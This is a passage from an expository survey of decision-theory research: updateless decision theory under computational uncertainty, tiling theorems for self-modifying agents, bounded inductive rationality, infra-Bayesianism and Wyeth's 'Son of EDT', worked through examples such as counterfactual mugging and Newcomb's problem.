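If the agent gives probability 0.9 to "whatever my beliefs are, Omega predicts my response to them correctly", it must give at least 0.9 to the same claim about any particular belief state. The agent can therefore apply what it knows from short, general sentences to long, specific ones.

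But UDT uses conditional probabilities, and universal instantiation does not guarantee that these are sensible. In the example, the agent leaves a probability of 0.1 for exceptions to the rule. Suppose it gives only 0.05 to the claim that it would refuse to pay in belief state L. All of that 0.05 could fall among the exceptions. The agent would then be certain that if it refused, Omega would be wrong, even though it is 90% sure that Omega is always right. This is a milder form of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has absurd expectations about an action it will not take.

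Demski and colleagues also suggest that expectations should add up, so that for any two uncertain quantities A and B,

E(A + B) = E(A) + E(B).

Without this condition, an agent could value the tails branch of counterfactual mugging at $50 and the heads branch at −$5, and still not value the whole policy at $45. Conditioning on a branch is useful only if the agent can combine the branch values into a value for the whole policy. A logical inductor's prices for large sentences are not guaranteed to meet this condition, since nobody corrects them.

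Demski and colleagues conjecture that additive expectations would help an agent reason sensibly about its policy, and that some version of these conditions would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to computational uncertainty. They expect any resulting tiling theorem to be more realistic than the ones they proved in 2025, though "still woefully unrealistic". They have not shown that one inductor can satisfy all the conditions at once while assigning sensible probabilities to its possible belief states.

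Soto and Demski had already tried to build such a theory. *Logically updateless decision-making* (2023) added rationality conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT for an agent with computational uncertainty. This showed that such a theory can at least be stated, but the work did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues later judged that version "not a very good one". The commenter who told Soto that agents should use every completed calculation had read and praised this work. The commenter saw the appeal of treating mathematical and empirical uncertainty alike but thought doing so caused too many complications.

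Logical induction has produced one limited tiling result, which *Seeking Collaborators* credits to Eisenstat. Under certain conditions, an agent that uses a logical inductor eventually learns to trust its own sequence of actions over any other sequence that an efficient program could produce, but only for a fixed number of steps. Demski hoped to improve on this result by combining open-minded updatelessness and the work with Soto. In 2024, Demski thought that computational uncertainty offered the clearest open problems and the easiest new theorems in tiling research.

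### Actions that might damage the agent

Demski's next theorem addresses another weakness of the 2025 results, which assume that only certain actions modify the agent and that these always work as intended. In *Communication & Trust*, a manuscript dated September 2025, Demski supposes that any action might disrupt the agent's computation. For example, a robot that walks across a wet floor could accidentally damage its processor and change what it does later. The agent has to consider this risk whenever it acts. It may also be unsure whether a deliberate modification would have the effect it wants.

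The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who heard Demski speak about tiling at a conference and suggested letting the instances of a UDT agent communicate instead of only guessing each other's choices. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), a first, informal proof sketch was wrong, and Demski discarded several drafts of a formal version.

In January 2026, Demski called the paper an incremental improvement. It describes self-modification more realistically but does not supply the beliefs about large sentences that computational UDT needs. The following month, in *Coherent Care*, Demski reported having many ideas for the next theorem but difficulty narrowing them down to an achievable step.

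That essay also discusses agents whose concepts change as they learn. An agent's early prior may assign no probability to a claim that the agent can express only later. Demski suggests that the agent's state could include a prior as well as its current beliefs, so that the prior could change too. This would be a form of open-minded updatelessness. By January 2026, Demski also hoped that *Condensation*, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, could help describe such changes formally.

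### An attempt to do without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript online by June 2026, tries to weaken the strongest assumption in the third tiling theorem of 2025, that an agent values "whatever I select" at least as highly as its best option. The manuscript does not name its author, but Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a "cyclic ablation paper" among their projects, and Kapelko (2025) is titled *Cyclic Ablation*.

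The first result allows the agent to undervalue its own selection by some amount ε. If the other assumptions of the 2025 theorem hold, no self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. This proof is sound because the original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and no later step enlarges the gap.

For example, the agent that valued its own selection at $5.50 when its better action was worth $6 has an ε of 50 cents, so it would pay up to 50 cents to rewire itself to take that action. An agent can have only a weak reason to rewire itself even if it doesn't know perfectly how well it will choose.

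In the manuscript's next setup, the agent faces the same decision many times and learns what its actions are worth. In each round, it picks a pair of responses, one for each of two observations, and receives a payoff whose average is fixed for that pair. Under the manuscript's conditions, the agent's average shortfall from the best pair's payoff tends to zero as the rounds continue, and the manuscript concludes that its average preference for rewiring itself also tends to zero.

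An agent's average estimated gain from modifying itself can tend to zero even if it sometimes has a strong reason to do so. Suppose the agent estimates that it would gain $5 by modifying itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in the others. Over a million rounds, this happens 1,000 times, for an average of half a cent. But an agent needs only one opportunity to make a permanent change, so a tiling theorem should limit the estimated gain in each round, or at least in every round after some point.

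Choosing pairs also makes the problem easier. An agent that picks both responses together can't get stuck pressing the red button twice, as a UDT 1.0 agent can, but this makes it closer to UDT 1.1. The result therefore does less to explain how an agent can trust a later decision it cannot predict.

The step from learning to self-modification has a gap. The agent learns what it earns by pretending to rewire itself and then taking the action that the rewiring would have forced. The manuscript assumes that real rewiring has the same true value and concludes that the agent will come to estimate that value correctly. But the agent has only ever pretended to rewire itself, so it could be right about the value of pretending and still greatly overestimate the value of real rewiring. Demski and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the agent itself values the two equally. The manuscript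 needs the same assumption about the agent's estimates.

In its main version, the manuscript makes two more assumptions about the agent's choices. One is that what the agent does after one observation carries no information about what it does after another. To show why this matters, the manuscript describes an action that yields 0.9 if the agent chooses well elsewhere and 0.2 if it chooses badly, and an alternative that yields 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases. The first action is better in both cases. But if taking it is a sign that the agent will choose badly elsewhere, and taking the alternative is a sign that it will choose well, the agent expects 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the alternative.

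The other assumption is that one action is best whatever the agent does elsewhere. This fails for the red and green buttons, because pressing green is better only if the agent also presses green the other time. The manuscript's conclusion mentions only independence and claims that it is enough to remove the need for omniscience, but the proof uses both assumptions. The proof also relies on additive expectations and universal instantiation, which Demski and colleagues had proposed but not shown to be sufficient.

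Another version of the argument replaces the assumptions about choices with exploration. The agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so it eventually learns how much utility each pair yields. This addresses the difficulty from the five-and-ten problem.

But each pair must have the same average payoff whether the agent is exploring or acting normally. Predictors can violate this condition, as in the earlier examples. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging repeatedly and predicts the agent from its usual behaviour. If the agent normally pays, it averages $45 per game. When it explores by refusing, it keeps its $10 on heads and still receives $100 on tails, for an average of $50. If the agent learned from this to refuse every time, Omega would soon predict refusal and the agent would receive nothing.

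The manuscript acknowledges that an agent facing a single decision cannot rely on exploration. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* had a similar limitation, because its method scored strategies by their average results over many digits of pi. Neither method alone gives an agent a sensible prior for a mathematical question on which it will act only once.

The manuscript also leaves open what happens when a successor runs its own inductor. The proofs use a single set of prices to compare keeping a policy with changing it. Two inductors could assign different prices to the same sentences, so the original agent would need a way to judge decisions based on beliefs it does not share. The manuscript suggests adapting the communication in Demski's 2025 theorem. The agent would send a description of the events that both it and its successor need to price, and of the standards those prices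 should meet, instead of a prediction of what the successor will do.

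## Can a different theory avoid the difficulty?

Under UDT, an agent judges policies by an earlier state of belief, and nobody has yet described a suitable state for an agent that can't finish its calculations. Some researchers have therefore looked for theories that require less. The least demanding of these does without counterfactuals and has the agent learn from the rewards it actually receives.

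### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given, so the agent never has to estimate it.

When the agent makes a choice, it states how much reward it expects. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Under this theory, the agent is rational if it meets two conditions.

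1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It has grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the record of the hypothesis must fall without limit.

The record after T rounds is

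Σ (r_t − h_t), summed over the test rounds up to T,

where r_t is the reward in round t and h_t is the promise. If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, its record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

Bets on digits of pi show how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can take either a sure payment of x_t or a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict these digits, they average 1/2 in the test rounds, so this hypothesis's record rises and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

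The agent's estimate therefore approaches or exceeds the larger of x_t and 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x_t is above 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis whose rewards keep falling short of its bids runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it try again later. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the program needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and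 that, apart from trivial cases, it can't meet the conditions with the same amount.

This design solves the five-and-ten problem, where Garrabrant's wealthy trader could keep a logical inductor wrong about the $10 bill. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises $10 keeps outbidding the others until the agent tries it and receives the $10. For the same reason, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

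The agent does not learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose it plays in every round and always pays, and Omega predicts this from its usual behaviour. On heads, a hypothesis can recommend refusing and promise $0, and the agent gets $0 whenever it tests that hypothesis. On tails, the agent has nothing to choose and gets $100, so a hypothesis that promises $100 is also accurate. The agent's estimates must eventually match both promises, so they average $50. But paying earns $45 on average, so the agent overestimates by $5 and violates the first condition. An agent that always refuses can meet both conditions while earning nothing.

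The criterion has this result because it is myopic. It concerns only the reward for the current decision, which the agent makes after the coin has landed. If the agent had to choose before each toss, it would learn to pay. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally choose in line with EDT on problems that involve predictors.

### Almost any bargain

Two such agents can also play a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, a result about which outcomes players can settle into. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. If an outcome, or a random mixture of outcomes, gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of agents meeting the criterion has play that converges to something arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent's long-run average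 payoff is at least its maximin payoff, as long as its hypotheses include some very simple ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each 2. Two of these agents can therefore learn to cooperate. Neither cares about later rounds, so they do not cooperate out of fear of retaliation. A hypothesis that recommends defection may predict a payoff of 3, but it gets 3 only if the other player cooperates during the test. If both agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, defection yields 1 and the hypothesis's record worsens.

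The theorem shows only what is possible, and a different pair of agents that meet the criterion may defect forever. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by swerving, so the drivers can't go on crashing in most rounds. But they may end up both swerving, taking turns, or having one driver go straight nearly every time. The criterion does not favor any of these outcomes, so it limits the losses from a commitment race but does not determine who gives way.

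### A decision faced once

These guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent that satisfies the criterion would still do so if its first million choices were random. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, arguing that no theory could specify the right odds for a single mathematical claim, or the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. An agent must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, but it does not have to do so from the start.

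The theory can still guide decisions in new situations, because the decisions in the series can all be different and a hypothesis can contain a general method, such as "prefer a sure 0.6 to any digit nobody can calculate". An agent with a long history of related choices would have well-tested methods to use on a problem it meets only once. But it could get that one problem wrong and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion also requires the agent to keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, which is dangerous if one of them recommends something irreversible. UDT was meant to give an answer for the single case, and this theory does not.

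### Planning for the worst prediction

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the aim of choosing a good policy in advance but changes what the agent believes. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" that people invented UDT to solve, and that nobody had fully formalized UDT before. The second claim leaves out proof-based versions of UDT such as Slepnev's, although those need a halting oracle.

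An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. An agent can't hold such a hypothesis about a world more complicated than itself, and a world that contains a predictor able to simulate the agent is one example. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For instance, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" contains every distribution under which this is certain, whatever the even-numbered bits do. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, but within each hypothesis it assumes the worst. The value of a policy π is

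V(π) = Σ P(H) × min E_μ(u | π), summed over the hypotheses H,

where the minimum is over the distributions μ in H.

The agent models Omega with a hypothesis in which Omega may make any prediction at all, and the agent receives infinite utility if its own action ever proves the prediction false. This stipulation looks absurd, but no observation will ever contradict it, because Omega's predictions don't fail.

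| | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays on heads | $45 | Infinite |
| Agent refuses on heads | Infinite | $0 |

The worst case for each policy is the one in which Omega is right, because a false prediction can't be the worst case. Paying guarantees $45 and refusing guarantees $0, so the agent pays. The same reasoning favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

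*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* removes the infinite utility. When an action contradicts the prediction, that branch loses its probability, and the missing probability stands for a logical contradiction. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, on a scale where receiving $100 is 0, receiving nothing is 10/11 (about 0.91) and paying $10 is 1. If the agent pays and Omega predicted this, its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the agent pays but Omega predicted refusal, the heads branch vanishes and the tails branch contributes 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.45. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.5 for paying, equivalent to $45, and 0.91 for refusing, equivalent to $0.

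With a biased coin, paying has the lower worst-case loss when the probability of heads is below 10/11, the same threshold as UDT's. An agent using the method also refuses to pay the blackmailer whose letter reveals whether there is a scandal, whereas an EDT agent pays.

### Updating without changing the plan

Infra-Bayesian agents do update, but by a rule that preserves the original plan. If such an agent only conditioned each distribution in its set on "heads", it would refuse to pay, as an EDT agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach to each distribution a constant that records the value of the branches the observation has ruled out.

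After heads, the tails branch is ruled out. If Omega predicted payment, the constant is 0.5 × $100 = $50, and paying now costs 0.5 × $10 = $5, for a total of $45. If Omega predicted refusal, the constant is zero. The agent therefore still compares $45 with $0. The drawback is that the correct update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the other branch, whereas Bayes' theorem uses neither.

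This construction also has the problem of a bad prior. The agent averages over its hypotheses with an ordinary prior, and the constants record what was at stake under each one. If Lizard World is among them, the reward there for refusing to pay Omega still counts after the agent has seen that it lives on Earth. When the interviewer asked what someone who adopts the theory in middle age should do, Kosoy's first thought was that they should choose the policy that would have looked best from birth.

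### Where the method fails

Kosoy's claim fails for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, where a UDT agent gets $1,000,000. An infra-Bayesian agent has to consider the possibility that the predictor expects it to take both boxes if it sees that the large one is full. The large box would then be empty, so the agent would never see it full and could do nothing to prove the prediction false. The worst case is therefore an empty large box, whatever the agent plans to do with a full one. The agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, to secure $1,000, and is indifferent about what to do when it is full.

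Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. The exact condition in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* is that there is an optimal policy π* such that any other policy that never visibly departs from π* is also optimal. If a problem meets this condition and the agent faces it repeatedly, a policy that is optimal in the infra-Bayesian model becomes optimal for the original problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

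A little noise restores the condition, for example if the predictor fills the large box 5% of the time even for agents that would take both. Over many rounds, a wrong prediction about an agent that would take only the full box is bound to be exposed. If the predictor were wrong in every round, about 60% of the probability (0.95^10) would remain after ten rounds, and less than 1% would remain after 100. The worst case therefore improves with repetition, and the agent learns to take the full box alone, but in a single round it is still indifferent.

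Kosoy suggests in the AXRP interview that pseudocausality may be a reasonable test of whether a problem is fair, but isn't sure. Two alternatives are to give impossible situations infinitesimal probabilities, which complicates the mathematics, or to make the agent occasionally act at random. Kosoy finds both a little hacky. The appeal to fairness is somewhat persuasive, since real predictors make mistakes. But a theorem about repetition is little help to an agent that meets a nearly perfect predictor only once.

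In the interview, Kosoy outlines an extension that would cover mathematical facts such as a digit of pi. In this extension, called Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has access to a computer that can run any program and treats it as part of its environment. The results of calculations then become observations, so an agent that is updateless about observations can be updateless about mathematics too. Kosoy says this handles counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin "in a rather elegant way". It also removes the awkward distinction between a digit the agent reads off a screen and one it calculates itself. But the agent still needs a prior over hypotheses that leave the digit open before it runs the program. Garrabrant's attempt with universal inductors failed at that point, and Kosoy only sketches in the interview how the extension would do better.

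### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Most of this research was theoretical until May 2026, when *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first working program. The program plays Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth 10a and taking both is worth 10(1 − a) + 1, so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The program switches at that point. However, it is given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, so it has nothing to learn. The test confirms that the method calculates the right answer from a correct model, but doesn't show whether an agent could find such a model by itself.

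The program does learn in another experiment. It chooses repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the program with Bayesian agents by their regret, which is how far they fell short of the best policy. When 99% of worlds were risky, median regret was 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian program and a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but about 610 for a Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the program's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior, because the program kept guarding against this loss.

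Assuming the worst thus protects against a bad prior, but it sacrifices a lot of reward when the world is safe. The program also handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

### Committing with what one knows now

Wyeth's alternative, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, needs no new mathematics. The agent uses EDT to choose a policy for its own future, based on everything it knows at the time. People on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of EDT" because an EDT agent that can rewrite itself would turn into it.

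An agent of this kind that expects a counterfactual mugging commits before the toss to paying, because the commitment is worth $45. If Omega first mentions the game after the coin has landed heads, the agent keeps its $10. A UDT agent would pay in both cases. Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask an agent to do well only on problems it could anticipate. The agent never has to reconstruct what it would have thought at some earlier date, so nobody has to choose that date or decide how much mathematics the agent should forget. If it has already calculated that the digit is even, it doesn't commit to paying if the digit is even.

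Wyeth admits that this may not help as much as it seems. An agent with an unrestricted ability to modify itself might start as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. It would then commit itself based on a poor prior, which is Wyeth's objection to UDT. Wyeth hopes that an agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should modify itself, and could at least use those results.

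However, the agent has a reason to commit while it is still ignorant. If it expects a mugging on a digit of pi, committing is worth $45 only before it calculates the digit. It also has a reason to commit early in a commitment race.

Wyeth argues that letting any new agent modify itself is unsafe unless someone can undo the damage, and that no decision theory is to blame for this. Once the agent has matured, its modifications may be sensible. This shifts part of the problem from the theory to the agent's builder, who has to decide when the agent knows enough to modify itself.

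EDT also doesn't tile, so the agent may keep modifying itself in ever stranger ways and end up with a policy that no simple principle describes. Wyeth suspects that people could still analyze how the agent behaves on the problems they care about. There may be no useful unified theory of rationality, in which case the best anyone can do is study important problems one by one. Wyeth stops short of endorsing this view, but would not be surprised if the part of rationality that can be unified looked like EDT and the rest like Son of EDT.

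The essay grew partly out of conversations with Daniel Herrmann, who makes a more radical proposal. He would drop counterfactuals and have an agent update on everything. This agent would not need to consult an old prior, or to imagine that a digit of pi was different or that 2 + 2 = 5. It would judge each action by what it now expects, given that it takes that action. Once Omega had announced heads, the agent would refuse to pay and would not regard this as a failure.

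This is consistent, and it suits anyone who accepts MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, but the older difficulties remain. An agent that foresaw the mugging would still have a reason to bind itself, and it would still need sensible expectations about actions it is almost certain not to take.
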